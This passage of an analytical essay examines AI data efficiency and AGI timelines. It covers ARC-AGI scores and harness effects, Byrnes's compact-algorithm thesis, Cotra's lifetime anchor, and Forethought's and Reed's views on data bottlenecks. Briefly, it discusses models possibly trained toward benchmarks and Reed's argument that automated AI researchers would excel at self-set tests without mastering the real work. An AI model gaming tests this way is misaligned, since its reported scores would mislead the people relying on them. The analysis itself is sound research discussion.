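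In ARC Prize's own analysis, published in August 2025, the model scored 32 percent on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for its size. An ordinary transformer of similar size came within about five percentage points of it, so the two-speed design contributed little. Repeated revision helped much more, with a single extra round adding 13 points. When the team trained the model only on the examples from the evaluation puzzles, leaving out hundreds of others, its score on the public puzzles fell only from 41 to 31 percent. Most of its performance therefore came from training on the puzzles it had to solve. The model also can't attempt a new puzzle without further training, because it identifies each puzzle by a label it learned in training and doesn't receive the examples as input when it answers.

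Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified the design further in *Less is More* (2025), which won ARC Prize's first prize for papers that year. Her Tiny Recursive Model replaces the two networks with a single two-layer network and keeps the repeated revision. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), by Keya Hu, Kaiming He and colleagues, instead treats the grids as pictures and uses a standard image-recognition network.

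| System | Parameters | Training data and augmentation | ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Only the puzzle it is solving; symmetries built into the network | 20% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | About 1,000 puzzles, up to 1,000 altered copies of each | 45% |
| *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* | 18 million | 400 puzzles with 1,000 generated examples of each, then altered copies of the puzzle it is solving | 54% |
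| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | About 1,000 puzzles, up to 1,000 altered copies of each | 40% |

Hu and her colleagues combined several networks and raised their score to 60 percent, about the same as the average person in one study. The largest of these systems came third, so size doesn't explain the differences between their scores. The systems did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where the Tiny Recursive Model scored about 8 percent and the combined image networks 11 percent. The winner of the 2025 competition on that test reached 24 percent with a pretrained language model of 4 billion parameters and a large supply of artificial puzzles.

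These networks show that a short program with little data can find an unfamiliar rule if its designers build in suitable assumptions. The EMPA program did the same for simple games. None of these networks can do anything beyond the kind of puzzle it was built for, so they are only indirect evidence that general intelligence has a compact core. They show that one kind of flexible reasoning takes less machinery than one would expect from language models.

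### From half a percent to a hundred

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. The first level of a five-level game counts for one fifteenth of the score, so even a model that matched people on every opening level and then got stuck would have scored 6.7 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43 and 0.18 percent for the next two models. Six months after the test's release, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly the maximum. The table uses figures from ARC Prize's *Results* and its reports on individual models.

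| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |

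A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, passes on its moves and controls what it remembers. The *Results* table doesn't name the harness for the November models, but it lists Astra at 99.95 percent, so their scores probably also come from the more generous harness. The early scores aren't strictly comparable with the later ones either. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that the organisers had reworded the standard prompt to invite models to carry information from one move to the next.

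Scores on the static puzzles predicted scores on the games poorly. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solves four in five ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scores under 3 percent on ARC-AGI-3. If both tests measured one ability to learn unfamiliar things, we would expect a smaller drop.

### Why the harness made such a difference

OpenAI investigated this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most the last 42 pictures.

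OpenAI then kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, while it produced a sixth as much output. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings is fairer for comparing models. It also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features available to Claude. If it had, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol that month came from the software around the models.

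ARC Prize has since tested models both ways. Its standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long histories. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent, depending on how much it was set to reason before each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that with the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 percent at every setting.

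The adapter seems the better choice for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget their plan after every move. It may favor the models somewhat, because they can consult a written record of their thoughts, while the human testers had no scratch pad. But the adapter only let Astra keep what it had learned and contains no advice about the games, so it can't explain how Astra worked them out.

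### Whether models failed because they couldn't see

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that people were reading too much into models' failures on ARC. He thought models were already within the human range on the first two tests, and that many of the puzzles they got wrong had very large grids or were hard for people too. He expected ARC-AGI-3 to be difficult for models mostly because a game produces a long series of pictures to interpret. A language model usually receives a grid as rows of numbers. In a grid 64 cells wide, two cells that touch vertically are 64 places apart in the text, so the model has to reconstruct shapes that people see at a glance.

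The image network's success on ARC-AGI-1 supports him. So does *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), which argues that perception matters more than planning in ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation disagrees. Its paper reports that in one game Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 percent by itself and 97.1 percent with a harness built by researchers at Duke. The paper concludes that the model could perceive the grids well enough. That doesn't quite follow, because such harnesses let a model write and run code that can find the objects in a grid for it. In another game, Opus 4.6 scored zero even with the same harness.

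OpenAI's experiment is better evidence that perception isn't the main obstacle on ARC-AGI-3. Sol received the same kind of text in both conditions, and its score nearly tripled when it had access to its earlier reasoning. Greenblatt may still be right about the static puzzles, which don't require carrying anything over from one move to the next.

Byrnes thinks the problem is how language models learn, so in his view better vision wouldn't fix it. The brain keeps changing its connections throughout life, whereas a model playing a game has fixed weights and can only combine ideas it acquired in training. Astra's results show that combining those ideas is enough to master a new game quickly. But the results contradict Byrnes less than they seem to, because ARC Prize deliberately restricts its games to ideas like objects, gravity and pursuit, which appeared many times in the training data. The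 games combine these familiar concepts in new ways, and people need no other concepts to play them either. Byrnes's own standard for AGI was founding and running a large company, which would require a system to develop and retain a great deal of new knowledge over years.

### Quick learning or long preparation

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that this is effectively human parity. Frontier models tend to either misunderstand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had instead expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than people to explore them, as the "broad capability first" view would also suggest.

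Astra seems to do this by inventing a shorthand for each game, which it used in its notes to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned to make. EMPA's designers had to supply a list of objects and the language for describing rules. Astra got only numbers and came up with a suitable language itself, presumably because pretraining had given it many concepts to choose from. So there is a fair case that broad pretraining now brings in-context data efficiency near the human level, at least in small worlds with fixed rules.

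The obvious objection is that companies may have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could have happened with the earlier tests. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles, then solves them, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the reasoning. The developer can repeat this millions of times. The paper argues that something like this did happen, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colour green when it saw a 3. In ARC puzzles 3 stands for green, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

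The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to prepare for because their mechanics overlap little with those of the 25 public games. ARC Prize also requires companies not to retain the games it sends them. But neither precaution prevents a company from making thousands of its own puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, and that Witness's creator considers this consistent with training aimed at one genre. ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and hidden games, but the comparison can't reveal much because it is unclear which set is harder. The 2026 paper called the public games easier, while ARC Prize's policy now describes them as harder.

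Outside ARC, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and the model could have read a lot about the original. People benefit from earlier games too: Dubey's players did so well in an unfamiliar game partly because they knew what ladders and keys were for. If Astra had practised on similar games, its learning would still be real, but it would show that Astra learns efficiently within a genre it knows, as an experienced gamer does. We couldn't assume it would learn as fast in a laboratory or a law office.

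Computation could also explain the scores. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for 90 minutes, during which they tried about nine games, so each attempt cost about $13 before bonuses. Even CompressARC takes 20 minutes on a puzzle that takes a person half a minute. Both systems use computation to get more from each example. By Byrnes's way of counting, the thinking between moves belongs in the total, but if we count only real actions, Astra does better than the median tester.

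### The data that the score leaves out

ARC-AGI-3 starts scoring when the first picture appears, so the score doesn't count what a model read beforehand. Astra could have trained on a thousand times as much text and would get the same score for the same moves. The score also leaves out the human testers' decades of experience. The test therefore can't show whether from-scratch data efficiency has improved. CompressARC comes much closer to measuring that, but only for puzzles whose symmetries its designers built into it.

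The scores also don't measure marginal data efficiency. Each game is small enough that a model can keep everything relevant in its notes, and the designers meant it to be solvable in about 20 minutes. Patel's complaint is about skills like drafting merger reviews, for which companies still train models on large numbers of expert examples. If in-context learning worked as well for that job as for puzzle games, a company could skip the training and give the model a manual and a few past reviews. Unlike a merger review, ARC Prize's games are fully predictable and have a definite winning condition.

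Models also lose their notes when each ARC game ends and start the next one from scratch. To test whether they can learn from experience across games, someone could let a model keep what it learned from 54 of the hidden games and see whether it needed fewer actions on the 55th.

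## Timing if a compact learning algorithm is waiting to be found

Suppose that general intelligence comes from one short learning algorithm that needs little compute, that the same algorithm lets a system learn from little data, and that nobody has found it yet. Machines will then reach human-level data efficiency when someone finds it and gets it working, regardless of how the data needs of today's models change. Even if the number of examples a language model needs for a new skill halved every year, so that a forecaster could calculate when it would match a person's, another method might replace language models before that date, and the earlier figures would not have predicted it.

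This inference depends on both compactness and bundling, the claim that broad capability brings data efficiency with it. A short, general learning algorithm can still use data inefficiently, so an engineer could find one and still have to make it data-efficient. Byrnes avoids this problem by expecting the algorithm to resemble the brain's, in which case it should need about as much data as a brain does.

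### Byrnes's dates

In *Foom & Doom 1*, from June 2025, Byrnes guesses that such a system will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050, and adds that nobody knows. He bases the early end on how fast AI has changed before. Large language models didn't exist until 2018, and GPT-4 followed five years later. In those five years the industry had to build huge data centres and train many experts, and a successor could use both. He doubts it will take less than five years, given the state of research on alternatives. He also thinks a hard problem could easily stay unsolved until 2050. These reasons support a wide range more than they support any particular date within it.

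Byrnes is more definite about what follows the discovery. Once the new kind of AI does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he expects superintelligence to take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in practically every field. *AI 2027* estimated millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects this to take about two years at most, and he thinks a single training run might be enough.

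Byrnes's main reason is his belief that intelligence has a simple core. He adds that the new system wouldn't learn by copying people. A language model learns from human text, which quickly gives it useful abilities but, in his view, also limits it to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did at board games. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in getting such a system to use language and do original intellectual work at all, and that any obstacle to superintelligence would have stopped it before that point. Developers could then improve it by making it larger, running it faster or letting copies share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could search some 100,000 neuroscience papers for what they were missing.

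If he is right, the public won't see data efficiency improve gradually. He expects the algorithm to stay obscure, with a few enthusiasts and perhaps some niche uses, until shortly before it becomes superhuman. A forecaster who watches only the leading companies' models would miss the algorithm's development.

### The lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra's draft report of 2020 is the best-known attempt to forecast AI from biology. As Epoch AI explains, her framework treats computation as the main obstacle, so she asked how much of it a world-changing system would take to train and when somebody could afford that much. One of her estimates, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a brain does while growing up. Byrnes goes through the calculation in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had estimated that matching a brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations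 a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

This computation would have cost about $10 million in 2019. Cotra then multiplied the amount of computation by a factor centred on 1,000, partly because the things people build tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. That brings it to 10²⁷. She also ruled out very low amounts, which may explain why CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, puts the median at about 10²⁸.

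The anchor assumes compactness because it includes only enough computation for one lifetime of learning, and none for repeating evolution's search. This can be enough only if the machine learns about as well as a child, so programmers must be able to write down whatever a newborn's brain starts with.

Cotra gave this anchor only 5 percent weight. She pointed out that several companies could already have paid for such a training run, and none had produced a transformative system. Existing models also needed far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Byrnes answered that companies can't run an algorithm before someone discovers it, and that the data needs of existing networks are no guide to those of a different kind of learner. Both answers hold up if the algorithm exists, but they aren't evidence that it does.

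Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the anchor before Cotra's adjustment. If the unadjusted anchor is right, hardware stopped being the obstacle years ago, and the date depends on when someone discovers the algorithm. That makes forecasting harder, because discoveries don't follow the fairly steady trends that computing power does. Cotra combined several anchors to reach a headline date in the 2050s. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), says this no longer seems plausible and that most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

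### Why Byrnes expects a gaming card to be enough

Byrnes thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already converted the work of neurons into computer operations. He would set the factor well below one, at least after engineers have had a few years to improve their code. For example, some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons pass a wave of activity around a loop. An engineer who understood what the circuit was for could replace it with one line of code that calculates a sine wave.

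In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a top gaming card at the time, could run a human-level AGI at human speed. His estimate starts from 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals crossing the brain's synapses each second and allows one operation for each. He would then divide by something like 100 because the AGI would not have to simulate neurons, so he considers 10¹⁴ operations a second a very cautious upper limit. The RTX 4090 does about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

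That figure is for running a trained system, but he thinks training would need little more. Turning a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate that the same ratio for language models is several hundred million. *Foom & Doom 1* therefore predicts that training will take a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, or about 2 × 10²² operations.

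At the speed given above, one RTX 4090 would need more than seven years for that. Byrnes suggests "many months", so he must be counting on further savings, some of which could come from less precise arithmetic. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are data-centre chips. Together these do about 10¹⁶ operations a second and would finish in just over three weeks.

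Memory is a weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised some 9,000 books nearly word for word. The new limit is about four times the card's own memory, though he kept his headline probabilities. Cannell had argued that training would take about 1,000 such cards, because of memory, not speed. Even if Cannell is right, a large AI company could supply that many immediately, so the disagreement affects who could build the system much more than when it could be built.

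### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that people look hard for ideas that would make a lot of money, so a vastly better way to build AI shouldn't stay undiscovered for long. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare where the potential profits are huge. His exceptions include Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat, which became popular in 2025 although nothing had prevented anyone from making it earlier. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody has proved it despite a million-dollar prize, but that doesn't mean the proof must be long, since many proofs look simple once found.

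The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis shows that an idea can be short and hard to find. But it is a poor argument for expecting the idea soon, because the hypothesis dates from 1859 and is still unproven. The more we attribute the lack of a discovery to its difficulty, the longer we should expect to wait. Byrnes relies most on the cortex, which he considers proof that an undiscovered algorithm exists. That answers Christiano's objection if Byrnes is right about the cortex, but it doesn't help predict when someone will find the algorithm.

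### Whether the first version would be weak

Greenblatt accepts that something very different from language models might replace them. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that people would have a poor version first. They might combine it with language models, and they would run it on large clusters because it would still be inefficient. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research with a much bigger system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He thinks the slow part would be improving the algorithm from perhaps a thousandth of the brain's efficiency to the brain's level.

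Games provide some evidence on each side. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to better than the best. But Go and chess programs took many years to improve from the level of ordinary players to that of champions. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times more computation, if engineers designed a suitable program for each level.

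Another commenter supported him by arguing that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many parts that were each useful when they appeared. On this view, engineers should get partial benefits from a partial copy. Someone else replied that inventors also developed the steam engine gradually, but a person copying a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

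Byrnes gives a similar answer. He agrees that early versions will be worse, but expects them to be worse even than language models, so nobody will have much use for them. He also doubts that engineers could speed up progress by making a brain-like system imitate people more. He argues that someone who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it would get in the way of understanding. Greenblatt thinks people do learn a lot by imitation, and that a machine with access to far more text could gain even more from imitation.

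On the narrower question of efficiency, Greenblatt seems to have the better case. Byrnes began his list of ways his hardware estimate could be badly wrong with the possibility that researchers will miss an important principle and make up for it with scale. A first version that needed 1,000 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor would take 10²⁷ operations, which is beyond a hobbyist but not obviously beyond a large company.

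If this objection is right, the first such system could arrive earlier, since nobody would have to wait for the efficient version. But the first discovery would no longer bring human-level data efficiency. Greenblatt expects the transition to take from six months to a few years, with some chance of a decade. During that time, forecasters would again have a trend to follow.

### Whether learning from less data takes more computation

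The LessWrong essay that tries to explain away the data-efficiency gap rejects the idea that the missing algorithm would save both data and computation, since most known ways to save one use more of the other. The author thinks training an AGI will probably take at least 1,000 times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can provide. Byrnes replied that he bases his low figure mainly on an estimate of what the brain computes, not on its data efficiency. Known methods are a limited guide to an undiscovered one. Still, if people's fast learning has several ordinary explanations, it is weaker evidence that such a method exists.

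Cannell made a more general objection in 2023, arguing that the brain is already close to the best possible trade-off between size, speed and energy for the kind of computation it does. Evolution arrived at similar solutions in distantly related animals, and AI researchers have since rediscovered many of them, so he thinks a radically more efficient design is unlikely to exist. He knew of possible savings of a few factors of ten, but expected developers to need much of that just to reach a powerful AGI. Each year of smooth progress makes him more confident in this view.

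| Training run or estimate | Operations |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's prediction for a brain-like AGI | about 2 × 10²² |
| One human lifetime, before Cotra's adjustment | 10²⁴ |
| Cannell's range for human-level training | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| GPT-4, as actually trained | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| One human lifetime with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ |

Cannell's range includes the computation GPT-4 used, which fits his view that language models are already about as efficient with computation as the brain. But GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than any person reads. Cannell's explanation is that the brain uses its computation to run a much larger network on much less data. Under the Chinchilla law, however, extra size alone would cut the data a compute-optimal language model needs by a factor of only seven or eight. So even if Cannell is right that computation can't fall much further, an undiscovered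 algorithm could still greatly reduce the data needed, though it would have to run in a data centre.

### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

Bouchard also thinks current methods lack something fundamental, but concludes that AGI is far away. In October 2025 he put the chance of AGI before 2032 at well under 0.1 percent. He argued that nobody knows what the next approach will be, and that even if someone discovered it soon, it would be extremely unlikely to become a working AGI within seven years. Byrnes objected that language models had gone from one or two obscure papers in 2018 to passing doctoral exams in 2025. Bouchard replied that roughly four decades passed between the invention of backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights, and the first great success of deep learning.

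Both examples are real, and the choice between them depends mostly on when one starts counting. Byrnes added that the right idea may already exist in some neglected paper, in which case part of the wait is over. He would start from about even odds for seven years, and said he wouldn't have objected to a figure of under 20 percent. Byrnes's position seems reasonable, because Bouchard offered an intuition about the speed of research, which can't support odds of a thousand to one. Bouchard also cited ARC-AGI-2, on which the best models scored under 30 percent at the time and now score over 90. This weakens his case against language models but doesn't affect his argument about how long a new approach takes to mature.

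The timing also depends on how much compute experiments need. Bouchard mentions a common estimate that the brain does about 10¹⁸ operations a second, as much as one of the world's largest supercomputers. If so, very few people can test new ideas at full scale. If Byrnes's estimate of 10¹⁴ is right, tens of thousands of groups can, and someone should find the algorithm sooner.

Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new approach, and denies that this puts it far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, from May 2026, he dates modern deep learning to 2010 and transformers to 2017, and applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The rule follows if we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap between two breakthroughs. When *a* years have passed since the last one,

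chance of waiting more than *r* further years = *a* / (*a* + *r*)

For a breakthrough as big as the transformer, *a* is nine, so the median wait is nine years, with a 25 percent chance of three years or less. For one as big as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of about five years or less. Alexander concludes that even people who think language models are a dead end should take seriously the possibility of AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

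The same formula gives a 25 percent chance of waiting more than 27 years in the first case and more than 48 in the second. He refers to these longer waits only by noting that the rule has a "heavy tail". He thinks the real wait will be shorter, because there are far more AI researchers than before. The calculation covers any breakthrough of a given size, so the next one might improve video generation but not data efficiency, and then the wait would start again.

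Alexander and Byrnes agree that a new approach could spread fast. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. He disagrees with Byrnes about who will make the discovery. He expects the big companies to stay with language models while scaling still works, then spend a few months trying alternatives and carry on at about the same pace. In that case, trends in today's models would predict the date of AGI fairly well, even if language models never become AGI.

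### What a yearly chance of discovery implies

A simple calculation shows how much the date depends on one number that nobody knows. Suppose the chance that someone finds the algorithm in any given year is *p*, provided nobody has found it before. The chance that it is still undiscovered after *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ. This falls to one half when

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *p*)

At 5 percent a year, the median is about 13.5 years, or the spring of 2040 if we count from October 2026.

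| Yearly chance | Median wait | Found within 5 years | Found within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 23% | 72% |
| 15% | 4.3 years | 56% | 98% |

It would be hard to show from the history of AI that 5 percent is a better guess than 2 or 15, yet these rates put the median anywhere from 2031 to 2061. Adding Byrnes's two years for development would move the 5 percent median to 2042. In 2021 he had guessed that turning a first rough program into a polished, large-scale one would take three to six years, by comparison with the seven years between the first success of deep learning and GPT-2.

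No constant yearly chance of discovery fits Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years from now very well. At 5 percent a year, the chance that the discovery falls in that range is almost exactly half. The rate that maximizes this chance, about 7.7 percent a year, raises it only to 54 percent. If Byrnes means much more than that by "probably", he must expect the yearly chance to start low and increase, which would also fit his doubts about the next five years.

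The yearly chance of finding the algorithm could plausibly rise, since the number of researchers keeps growing and AI systems may do more of the searching. If the chance started at 2 percent a year and doubled every five years, the median time to discovery would be under 13 years, compared with 34 years at a constant 2 percent. But the easiest ideas may be found first, so growing effort might only keep the chance constant.

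Continued failure should also lower our estimate of the rate. Suppose we consider annual rates of 2, 5 and 15 percent equally likely today. The median wait is then about 11.5 years. If ten years pass without a discovery, the 15 percent rate becomes unlikely and the 2 percent rate becomes the most probable of the three. The median remaining wait is then about 18 years, which moves the median date from about 2038 to about 2055.

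## Timing if broad but data-hungry systems come first

These waiting times assume that people do the searching. But if broad capability can arrive without data efficiency, AI systems might learn to do AI research while they still need far more examples than a person for each new skill. They could then work on data efficiency themselves. The date when machines match people's data efficiency would depend on when AI systems take over most AI research and how long they need after that.

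AI research is an obvious first use for a data-hungry system. An AI company already has the code, experiment records and staff, so it can gather examples of this work more easily than examples of surgery. A computer can also check many of the results.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, centers on this sequence. A reader questioned it in an online discussion, writing that the world would look strange if machines automated research before they became data-efficient. Repair technicians would become extremely valuable because they can handle one-off problems. Builders would make much of the world resemble an Amazon warehouse, where robots meet few surprises. Companies would record everything people did to get data for their machines.

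One of the scenario's authors replied that this would happen only if machines stayed less data-efficient than people for a long time. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, starts in early 2027 with "very data-inefficient AIs", and AIs surpass human data efficiency by the end of that year. The reader answered that everything then depended on whether inefficient systems could design efficient ones, and would probably have bet that they could not.

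Natural selection produced the human brain, so a wasteful process can produce an efficient learner. But natural selection took far too long to be evidence that this could happen in less than a year.

### Forethought's case that data slows progress without stopping it

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines that schedule in more detail in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), which divides the future into three phases. In the first, companies scale up their models until AI matches people at AI research. The second is a software intelligence explosion, in which automated researchers improve AI very quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly. In the third, the resulting systems learn the rest of the economy's jobs.

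The first phase ends at what Forethought calls AI-human parity, when a company's AI systems alone would make about as much research progress as its human researchers alone, using no AI developed after 2020. The AI systems would still be worse than people at learning from little data and applying what they learned to new situations, but they would compensate with greater speed, broader knowledge and far greater numbers. Because people and AI would have different strengths, Forethought guesses that together they might contribute ten times as much as people alone.

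Reaching parity could be slow. Companies have plenty of code to train on but few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, they may have to build practice tasks for most parts of the research process. Forethought concedes that this might delay automation significantly, so its reassuring conclusion applies mainly to what happens afterwards.

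During the explosion itself, it expects poor data efficiency to impose a "paradigm tax". A current model understands transformers because it has read millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use them. If AI systems invented something equally important, there would be no such material to train on. A person might learn the new technique from one good paper, but a data-hungry model wouldn't. AI systems could therefore match people on existing techniques but fall behind on the ones they had just invented. They could write many varied examples of the new technique or improve how models learn, but either would take time and computation away from other research. GPT-6 Astra's quick mastery of new games suggests that the tax may be small for ideas simple enough to explain in a prompt.

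Progress may also slow when the training data becomes as good as human experts can make it. Companies now improve their data largely by paying experts for what they already know. To improve the data beyond that level, AI systems would have to create better examples themselves. They could think about a problem for a long time and train on the result, or set themselves problems whose answers are easier to check than to find. Forethought points out that reinforcement learning already produces some data of this kind, but expects producing it to take more work than recording an expert.

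According to Forethought, progress would keep accelerating anyway, because these difficulties make every step longer by about the same proportion. Some invented numbers show why that matters. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months, and each later one takes 70 percent as long as the one before. However many improvements there are, the total never exceeds

12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

If data problems make every step 50 percent longer, the limit rises to 60 months, but each step still takes 70 percent as long as the last. Forethought would be surprised if such problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

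The conclusion changes if the handicap grows. If it multiplied by 1.5 at every step, the steps would take 18 months, then 18.9, then 19.8, so progress would slow. Some growth seems likely at first, because most human writing about AI would still be useful after one new technique, but much less of it would be after ten. The growth couldn't continue forever, since human writing can't become worse than useless and better learning methods would eventually remove the handicap. I therefore find Forethought's limit of a factor of two less convincing than its claim that progress would eventually speed up.

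A lack of computing power could be a bigger problem. Some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs, and Forethought says it is very plausible that this could prevent a software explosion. Forethought leaves this problem out of its verdict because it counts it as a shortage of compute, not data. But most known ways to save data use extra computation, so a shortage of chips would also slow research on data efficiency.

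If the explosion does happen, Forethought expects AI to match or exceed human data efficiency by the end of it. It isn't sure that training from scratch will reach that level, because nobody knows how much the data efficiency of language-model training has improved. It is more hopeful about better in-context learning, practice on synthetic data and a large automated search for new approaches.

Forethought argues that a learning method developed on digital tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory, because learning algorithms generalise well even though trained networks don't. AlphaZero's training algorithm produced strong players of both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop a method on some digital tasks, test it on very different ones, such as using accounting software, and keep only what worked on both.

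The new systems would still need examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Firms might refuse to share data that gives them an advantage, though an AI company could offer a model that works only for the firm that supplied the data. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

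### Jobs that leave no record

Tom Reed, formerly of the research centre GovAI, thinks this underestimates how much has to happen outside the data centre. His essay *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) is named after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. He expects isolated AI researchers to become excellent at whatever tests they set themselves, without becoming equally good at the work those tests represent.

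Reed argues that models become good at what they practise. He cites the company Mechanize, which describes one engineer spending a week building a practice environment to fix a single failure in a frontier model. Programmers' code is itself a record of their work, but in most other jobs the available text describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed compares learning from such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says that if no record of a task exists, even a learner thousands of times more data-efficient has nothing to learn from.

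Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test, so a model can improve its score without producing more usable code. He also borrows an argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Much of what a business needs to know doesn't exist until customers choose what to buy, so no simulator can contain it beforehand. His own example is Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, in which the strategy he spends weeks planning is useless within five minutes.

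Reed's point about missing data is weaker than it looks, because people also start most jobs without such data. A first-time founder has no record of her own investment talks to study, but she learns from the first few. A machine as data-efficient as a person could do the same, so its data efficiency would be valuable as soon as somebody put the machine to work. Reed does show that some learning has to wait for real events, such as an investor's answer, which more computation can't speed up.

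He also argues that automated researchers couldn't judge a new learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems, which evolution had. This objection matters more for when data efficiency arrives, but I think Forethought has the stronger case on it. An AI company has access to many kinds of digital tasks, and one algorithm, DreamerV3, has already learned many different games and simulations. Reed's objection is stronger for skills that take a long time to learn. Researchers may have to wait a year to find out whether an algorithm can learn from a year in a job, and they would probably need several attempts.

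*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports two views of the timing. One side thinks AI could start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, while the other expects the necessary advances to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or more. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, says "The market economy will find a way". Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their job. He thinks it would take months just to collect enough data, and that the first attempt to use it would fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds practice environments for frontier developers, says his business already struggles to find enough experts.

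### Whether more research labour would produce the missing ideas

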